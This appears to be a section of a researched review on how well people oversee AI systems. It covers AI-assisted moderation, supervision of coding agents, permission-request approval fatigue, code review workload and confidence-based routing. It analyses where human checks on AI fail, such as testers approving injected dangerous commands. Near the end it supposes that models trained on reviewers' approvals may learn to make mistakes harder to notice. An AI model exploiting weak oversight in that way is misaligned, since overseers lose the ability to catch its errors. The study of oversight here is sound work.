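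In *HateBuffer*, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to protect moderators' well-being by using a language model to replace offensive expressions with milder ones and by hiding the name of the group under attack. They also measured how well participants judged the comments. Eighty people in South Korea, 11 of whom had worked as moderators, each judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments with the key words marked. A second saw comments with the target hidden, a third saw softened wording, and a fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. The table converts the reported averages into numbers of comments.

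| What the group saw | Hateful comments deleted (of 50) | Ordinary comments deleted (of 50) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 31.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 27.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Softened wording | 33.5 | 3.5 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 35.5 | 6.5 | 25.2 |

The people who could reveal the originals deleted more hateful comments than any other group, but they also deleted more ordinary ones. They seem to have been more willing to delete comments in general, rather than better at recognizing hate, and their overall accuracy was the same as for people who saw the original text. With only 20 people in each group, the differences in accuracy and in hateful comments deleted were not statistically significant, but the difference in time was. People who saw softened wording took about 40% longer, so even if the extra deletions of hateful comments were real,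 they would not have made up for the lost time.

It is also doubtful that softening the wording protects moderators. Three-quarters of the group that saw only softened wording said it had helped protect their well-being, and people rated softened comments as less hateful. But mood worsened and tiredness rose about equally in all four groups. The sessions lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how months of softened text would affect someone who reads hate speech for a living. A platform might reasonably accept slower review to keep its staff healthy, but Park and colleagues' measurements don't yet show that softening would have that benefit.

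### Advice about who is right

Some moderators have to settle disputes as well as judge posts. On Dianping, a Chinese review site, volunteers decide whether a customer's complaint or the business's reply is more reasonable. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who use such sites, but are not professional moderators, to judge 70 disputes each, at a suggested pace of ten a day to match the site's workload. Half of them also saw a verdict with reasons, presented as coming from an AI but written by the researchers based on the judgements of real volunteers.

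Many of the disputes contained an added phrase that could make one side sound more powerful, such as a reference to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation or technical jargon. Li and colleagues checked whether the phrase changed people's judgements. Without advice, five kinds of phrase shifted judgements towards the business, in some cases even when the customer had used the phrase. Participants said in interviews that a threat from a business sounded official, while one from a customer sounded emotional.

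The advice weakened four of these five biases, and the bias for jargon was no longer statistically significant. In disputes that contained a threat, people with the advice sided with the customer 12 percentage points more often than people without it. Several people said the advice had directed them back to the points in dispute. These results fit the hopeful account of assistance.

But the advice strengthened the bias towards a business when the dispute mentioned platform rules. It also created a bias towards statements that contained a web link, even though the links, which the researchers had inserted, led nowhere. One participant explained, "given the verification by AI, I perceive them as more trustworthy". Nobody had verified anything, but the participant assumed the AI had and so saw no need to check.

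How the advice was written also mattered. Advice that listed faults in the case against the customer moved people significantly towards the customer, while advice that listed merits of the customer's case did not. A platform could therefore change its moderators' decisions by rewording the reasons in the advice, even if the advice gave the same verdicts.

Li and colleagues measured how far a phrase swayed these moderators but had no correct answer for each dispute, so it's hard to say how much better the moderators judged overall. A genuine reference to a rule may also deserve some weight. The advice was always sensible, so the experiment doesn't show what bad advice would do. Nobody saw the same advice under a human name, so we can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of calling it AI.

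### From helping moderators to replacing them

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. By June, AI was doing about half of the company's content review. Hutchinson reports a target of 90% of all review by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same *Financial Times* reporting, says the share will pass 90% only for some types of content. The difference matters because spam review is much easier to automate than satire review.

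The *Financial Times* reported that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality, citing the tests in which AI made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations. In an earlier test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta reported that AI found twice as many violations as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says its AI recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a person. If AI can find violations that reviewers would have missed however much time they had, replacing some human review could make moderation better as well as cheaper.

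These tests depend on people to supply the right answers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently does better than existing methods. The published figures don't cover people who judge with the AI's help, so they can't show whether replacing moderators works better than assisting them.

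heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the AI's training also included appeal decisions made by the reviewers it is replacing. Slang and coded insults change quickly, so the models will need new examples, and a smaller staff will produce fewer of them. If those reviewers see the AI's verdict before deciding, some of their decisions will also repeat its mistakes, as can happen with the case history at Elastic.

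Meta's employees describe the change less favourably than the company does. One insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the AI had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. According to Harrison Dupré's summary of that report, they also said that users found it harder than before to get wrong decisions corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that the company cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce. The cuts included staff on the teams that deal with abuse of the platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South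 Asia*, a critical article from a digital-rights network.

Meta's own statistics show no general collapse in accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of removals that were correct at just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). On Instagram, wrongful removals fell from about 13 in every hundred removals to eight while AI took over much of the review. The employees could still be right, because a worldwide average can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse, and the figures stop in June, five months before the complaints to the *Guardian*. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that doesn't show how accurately they judge content in each language.

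Automation can also produce far more errors than one careless moderator could. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

TikTok has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 it put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk, after planning similar cuts in Berlin. The company said it was concentrating this work in fewer places and using advances in technology. The Communication Workers Union, which represents some of the British staff, objected that the AI taking over was not ready. A week after the British announcement, TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation in the European Union was 99.2% accurate in the first half of the year, slightly better than in the previous six months.

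### What outsiders can learn about errors

That European figure exists because of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires large platforms to report on their moderation and record individual decisions in a public database. The law also lets users challenge a decision, first with the platform, which may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint, and then with an independent body. As a result, outsiders know more about moderation errors, but much less than they might assume from the precise percentages.

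Outsiders can't tell from TikTok's next report whether its moderation got worse as the company cut staff. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had later been confirmed as accurate, which implies an error rate of 2.4%, up from 0.8% in the previous report. But the older figure describes TikTok's moderation systems in general, while the newer one covers only decisions that no person had reviewed beforehand. The new report also counted comments for the first time, and the number of removals rose from 27.8 million to 112 million. Comments may be harder to judge because they are short and often make sense only as part of a conversation. At an error rate of 2.4%, the roughly 105 million automated removals in that half-year included about 2.5 million mistakes.

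A percentage can also look reassuring because it includes many irrelevant cases. In its 2025 report, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and also that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first divides them by hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which nobody had any reason to remove.

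The figure for appeals looks much worse. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the law took effect, or about 50 million. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions are wrong.

The reversal rate alone doesn't show how many removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30. If everyone with a wrongly removed post appealed, and the platform recognised every mistake, 3% of the removals were wrong. If only one in five of those people appealed, the same 30 reversals would mean that 15% were wrong. A platform that makes appealing harder could report fewer reversals without making fewer mistakes.

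Independent bodies, unlike platforms, don't review their own decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People who take a dispute this far are an even more select group than those who appeal to the platform, so this figure is no better an estimate of the general error rate than figures from platform appeals. It does suggest that platforms' own checks miss many wrong decisions. But "wrong" usually means wrong under the platform's own rules. The Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions, which a company can rewrite.

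None of these figures gives the catch rate of human reviewers. A reversal doesn't show whether an AI made the first decision alone, a person made it alone, or a person approved an AI's wrong verdict. If a company gave its moderators a tool that made them agree with the AI more often, the reversal rate might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how good the AI was and who chose to appeal.

Harmful posts that everyone missed are even harder to count, because nobody appeals when a post stays up. Meta estimates how common they are by labelling samples of content, and the result depends on who does the labelling. In its report for the third quarter of 2025 and again in the next one, Meta attributed some apparent rises in violations to better reviewer training, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

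In March 2026, Meta said that it would also start using AI for this measurement and that its next reports would reflect the change. The next report showed nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from about 0.10% of views to between 0.07% and 0.08%. Meta credited the drop to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the samples, any kind of post that neither recognises will stay on the platform and be left out of the estimate of what the platform failed to remove.

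## Does the same problem arise when people supervise AI systems?

Security analysts and moderators mostly judge what other people have done, with an AI advising them, whereas someone who supervises an AI agent judges the AI's own work. An agent works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. When it presents the work as finished, often with passing tests, it still gives a kind of verdict, which the supervisor can accept without checking.

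### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function. The participant could read it, edit it, run it or ask the agent about it, and handed it over once it had passed a set of automatic checks. In a third of the tasks the code was correct. In another third it failed the checks because of a mistake, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining third the code passed the checks but had a hidden mistake that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

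One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of the 36 hidden mistakes in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the mistake, so their ratings would have been almost no help to a manager trying to tell whether a mistake remained.

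In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did something beyond the compulsory checks, but often it was generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced output that exposed the mistake, but in five of those they looked at the output and didn't see what it meant. Unlike Skitka's students, who could have caught the aid's errors by glancing at a gauge, the programmers had to work out what might be wrong before they could test for it.

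Tasks in which participants fixed the hidden mistake took 10.8 minutes on average, and tasks in which they missed it took 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code and testing it again after the mistake was found, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught the rest. Participants who fixed the mistake also went without typing for a larger share of the task (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their activity could easily underrate the careful ones.

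Participants improved in the second round, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the mistake. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Part of the gain may therefore come from practice or suspicion of the experiment, and might not carry over to ordinary work.

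Seeing a failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden mistake came directly after a task with failing checks, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). These figures come from only 12 and six people, respectively, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. If the effect is real, it would rarely help people supervising a good agent, because nearly all of a good agent's hidden mistakes follow a run of correct work.

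Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Nobody in the experiment wrote the functions by hand, so the results can't show whether people deliver more mistakes with an agent than without one. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. The experiment does show that passing tests and a confident reviewer are weak evidence that code is correct, even when the reviewer has done some checking.

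### Using one AI to check another

An obvious remedy is to give the reviewer an AI assistant to help with the checking too. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple version of this in 2022. They let participants discuss questions with an unreliable chatbot. The participants mostly could not answer the questions themselves, but experts could, which allowed the researchers to mark the answers. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were about long passages of text. On both kinds, participants with the chatbot scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and higher than people working unaided. Many researchers took this as a sign that people could supervise models that knew more than they did.

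In 2024, OpenAI tried a more specialised assistant called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code so that the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while people paid to review the code caught about 25%. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

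That is a very large gain in catch rate for a team that would otherwise rely on unaided reviewers. Adding human reviewers to CriticGPT reduced false alarms, which can waste hours of an engineer's time or lead someone to wrongly override correct code. But it did not noticeably increase the number of bugs found, so a bug that CriticGPT missed would probably get past the reviewers working with it too.

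### Supervising an AI that is usually right

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues doubted that Bowman's participants had succeeded by questioning the chatbot skilfully. In *Confirmation bias*, they reanalysed the conversations and found that longer questioning went with worse results. On the exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended with the wrong one 5.6. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

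Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have used a much simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. A person and a chatbot who know different things can score higher together this way than either would alone, even if neither detects an error. The message counts don't prove that this happened, because a hard question would both lengthen the conversation and make a wrong answer more likely. The questions about long passages also showed no such pattern, so the gain there needs another explanation. But if the simpler strategy explains the gain on exam questions, that gain will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their supervisors know.

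Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, discussed it with the AI for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes) and then answered again. They could not look anything up. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better to copy them. If the study had compared people only with their unaided selves, the result would have looked like a success.

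The published counts show where the difference arose. The AI was wrong on one of each participant's questions, and 72 of the 192 participants ended up answering that question correctly. Per hundred questions, participants corrected about nine of the AI's 25 wrong answers but gave wrong answers to about 13 of the 75 questions it got right. Tossing a coin would have corrected 12 or 13 of the wrong answers, but it would also have produced far more errors on the questions the AI got right.

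The 72 successes overstate the participants' skill. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In four, the participant had apparently meant to choose the wrong answer. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Scalable oversight depends on this skill, which worked on about a fifth of the AI's errors. It may not work as well on stronger models, since the questioner can't find a contradiction if a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

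Half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. On the questions the AI got wrong, however, they were clearly more accurate than the others, and they were not measurably worse on the rest. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, which makes a chance result more likely. Participants who read both arguments were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

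The two arguments amount to one round of debate, an older proposal in which copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In previous experiments, debate beat advice from a single model, but the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is right much more often, and its good record makes people more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check GPT-4's answers. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems. Half of them also received questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to test its answer.

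The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group beat GPT-4's 75%, despite roughly 1,700 hours of research between them. The list seemed to do slight harm among the first 67 people, but not among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The list probably failed to help partly because its questions were weak. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful to a non-expert.

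The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when the answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. For example, an answer about contract law may state three rules correctly and then apply the wrong one. Someone who looks up the rules and confirms all three then trusts the conclusion more. The first group's instructions to spend any spare time verifying claims in the AI's answer may have encouraged this. But later participants, who had no such instruction and had money at stake, also became more confident in wrong answers.

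Bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have been wrong because easily found sources supported the wrong answers, and those sources would mislead an unbiased researcher too. A group that researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers could help to settle this. Recchia and colleagues recruited one, but it had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Nearly all those who saw the answers scored close to GPT-4 itself, so its help may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores.

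AI-assisted review can fail because the assistant is weak or the list of questions is poor, even if the general approach is sound. In Google DeepMind's experiments, for instance, raters did better when they saw the evidence without the verdict.

### Permission requests

In these experiments people had several minutes for each judgement, but people supervising coding agents often spend only a second or two. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

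Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, just as a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which is more informative. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, but it suggests that people read plans. Plans also arrive less often than permission requests and concern a question the user cares about.

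Anthropic tested whether people actually read permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands. The table combines the published counts.

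| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to using a person as a second line of defence. Testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%. Putting these testers behind the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

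Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the experiment probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they would lose nothing if a file was deleted, whereas a programmer may look harder at a command that could destroy a month of their own work. The decline over the session may also partly reflect differences between people, since testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones. The announcement also doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in this experiment, so it compares people and the check only on what they caught.

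Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that people could do several times better on their own projects and still miss most dangerous commands. Many users had in effect stopped reviewing already. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Most of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. For these users, as for a security team that leaves half its alerts unopened, the automated check replaced very little human review.

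Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if people who no longer answer dozens of routine requests read the few important ones properly. Anthropic's figures show that company users of the automated mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is a gain in throughput, but not whether they read the important requests properly.

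### Slower review

The evidence so far suggests that people approve an AI's work too easily, but the largest study of working programmers points the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, making use of differences in when firms adopted them. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

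Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the figures from the November version, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Adopting agents increased lines of code by 44% and pull requests (proposed changes that await approval) by 36%. Completed tasks rose by only about 14%, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. The time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56%, and comments per change rose by 39%.

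Woodruff, who writes about software development, had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it unread. He changed his mind after reading the study, which found that firms had moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that review is still working despite the heavy workload.

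The figures support a more modest version of that claim. Review labour grew by 43% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers kept pace with the volume but spent roughly as much effort on each line as before. Reviews may have taken longer largely because changes waited while reviewers dealt with others. The extra comments and revisions could mean that reviewers had become more vigilant or that the code was worse. Chen and Stratton's economic model attributes the bottleneck to worse code.

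Bug reports are also an imperfect measure of missed errors. Some mistakes stay hidden for months, and Woodruff notes that the study has no data on outages. He also suspects that firms willing to pay for such detailed tracking are better run than most. Still, if reviewers had begun approving everything, approval times should have fallen, but they rose by more than half. This is good evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping at ordinary firms that will have to maintain the code they review.

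The contrast with permission requests probably comes from how the two kinds of review are organised. A pull request usually goes to a colleague who knows that part of the program. In Chen and Stratton's data, 83% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. The colleague can send it back, and may have to deal with the consequences of approving it. A permission request interrupts the person who wants the task finished, and approving it is the quickest way to continue.

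Other researchers also conclude that human work now limits output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in released software, and attributed the difference to the human steps in between. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Review is one of these steps, and firms have a strong incentive to shorten it. In Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding has.

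Firms could obtain that speed by making review easier or by doing less of it. Most of those in the study have already adopted AI review tools, although people still do most of the reviewing. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents, found that reviews by software already outnumber reviews by people for some of them. It also suggests that some code might safely get less attention. In popular projects, agents' changes showed warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and needed no more repair work per line. But compared with the same baseline, the odds that a project would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent and about 30% higher for the worst. A firm that relaxed review for all AI code would therefore relax it for the worst agent as well as the best.

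### The oversight gap in AI research

The firms that build AI face the same pressure, with more at stake. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A laboratory could comply on paper by having somebody click "approve".

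One way to think about whether such approval is keeping up is the *oversight gap*, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper also distinguishes the oversight people carry out from their capacity for it, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available. A company may have the capacity and not use it, because oversight costs money or delays a release.

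Automation can shrink the gap. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments have more time to check results. Agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't tolerate. AI may also produce better tools for oversight, and capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the checking needed.

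Automating AI research can widen the gap in similar ways. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review, and may make errors that are harder to notice. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that helped them spot problems. Each decision may also matter more, because a single new model could bring a bigger jump in ability. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which adds to the oversight needed later.

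The gap between the errors AI systems make and the errors reviewers catch can widen even as the systems improve. Suppose a laboratory's agents run ten times as many experiments as its staff used to, with half the error rate. There are then five times as many errors to find. If reviewers have twice as much time as before and are as effective per hour, they will find at most twice as many errors. The experiments are more reliable on average and reviewers catch more errors than before, but far more errors also go uncaught.

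Chan and colleagues present these as possible effects and propose measures that would show which ones dominate. They note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. The evidence from software firms covers one part of the question, showing that demand for review rose and that firms met it by moving people into reviewing. Chan and colleagues worry that AI companies might instead respond by employing fewer researchers.

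### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that people are not only failing to keep up with agents but also losing the ability to oversee them. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent weakens the skills that supervision requires.

The argument begins with the claim that supervising an agent takes more effort than anyone can sustain for long. The supervisor must follow a plan while the agent carries it out, judge each step as an expert would, foresee side effects, and pursue the goal they are using the agent for. So people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, as Bainbridge argued of factory operators, people who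 no longer do the work lose the skill to supervise it, and an agent's user often had no training as a supervisor to begin with.

The hidden mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me* and the testers' approvals of dangerous commands fit the first half of this argument well. The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation, people's own accounts of losing focus or skill, and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. None of this measures whether someone who has supervised coding agents for a year catches fewer mistakes than before. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) acknowledge in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents did no worse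 at finding hidden mistakes than people who rarely did. This is weak evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' claim, which would predict a difference, because the study had only 36 people and didn't track them over time.

They anticipate several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only people who read them attentively, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. Recchia's second experiment supports this reply, since a list of things to check did not help even people who had 20 minutes for each question.

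The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that oversight doesn't require one person to watch everything. A company can have software check routine actions, ask people to decide a few things they can judge, and send finished work to a colleague who knows it. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied kept up something like careful review under a much heavier load, largely by moving staff. On this view, permission requests are a badly designed task, and people's failure at it is weak evidence about their ability to oversee agents in general.

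Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this. Their remedies include automated checks, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and reviewing related actions together. They also recommend regular practice without AI, which a better interface can't replace. The remaining disagreement is whether a person who sees only a few selected decisions will stay skilled enough to make them well. Chen and Stratton's reviewers mostly knew the code already, and many presumably learned it by writing it. If agents write most of the next generation of programs, fewer people will learn them that way.

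A better division of labour would not by itself remove another risk, which arises when companies train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers pass work that is fluent, confident and easy to skim, the next model will learn those qualities, which make its mistakes harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but do not measure it. They propose that before companies train on approvals, they compare them with an independent measure of how well people checked the work. Otherwise, each hidden mistake that a confident programmer approves may count as an example of good work.

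## Is it better to send people only the cases the AI is unsure of?

If people approve nearly everything an AI shows them, a company could ask them to review fewer cases. Confidence-based routing lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people, but reviewers then never see the AI's confident mistakes.

### How routing works

The designer first needs an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right on each item. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining answers that gave that verdict. Other researchers look up the probability a model assigns to the words "true" and "false", or prompt the model to rate its confidence.

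The next step is to calibrate these numbers, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. One way is to take items with known answers, group them by the AI's raw confidence, and replace each group's raw figure with the share of the AI's verdicts that were correct. The designer then sets a confidence threshold. The AI's verdict stands in cases above the threshold, and people decide the rest.

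*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds on a single score for yes-or-no questions. The software accepts items above the upper threshold, rejects items below the lower one and sends those in between to people. In the paper's simulations, sending people more items eventually brought almost no further benefit.

Sending uncertain cases to people changes accuracy, compared with using the AI alone, by the share of items sent multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on those items. Routing works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. Calibration doesn't guarantee either condition. An AI that is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence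 doesn't show which items it got wrong.

Where both conditions hold, sending reviewers only the uncertain cases also makes their job easier. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but on 39.5% of those where its confidence was lowest. To correct more verdicts than they spoiled across all sentences, a reviewer would have to be more than seven times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a correct one. On the low-confidence sentences, they would have to be just over one and a half times as likely. The research on rare targets also suggests that people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common.

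### Routing fact-checks at Google DeepMind

The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each one to establish the right answer. Jain and colleagues then had 475 paid raters judge the sentences without help, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence, and took the majority vote.

They set the threshold at 62% confidence, which sent 280 sentences (15%) to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, which meant about 30 fewer errors. Having people decide every sentence would have taken nearly seven times as many ratings and lowered accuracy, since their majority vote was right on only 80.6% of the full set.

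The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. But a range of thresholds gave better results than the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing one particular threshold.

They then tested whether AI assistance could help people with the doubtful sentences. This was a hard test because the AI fact-checker was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The groups averaged 72 people.

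The only selection that clearly helped showed raters the search results and chosen quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. Most of the gain came from sentences the AI had judged correctly, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, statistically no different from the unaided 61.5%, so the quotations didn't noticeably help people catch its errors, but they didn't mislead people either.

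Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but the overreliance described earlier roughly cancelled out this gain. Adding a confidence score did not solve the overreliance, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and, on these sentences, always low. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also relied on the AI too much. Those who saw only a verdict did slightly worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance.

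In another group, raters saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but at 64.9% they were no more accurate than people without help. They had about twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored the text. In a group that saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy didn't reduce overreliance.

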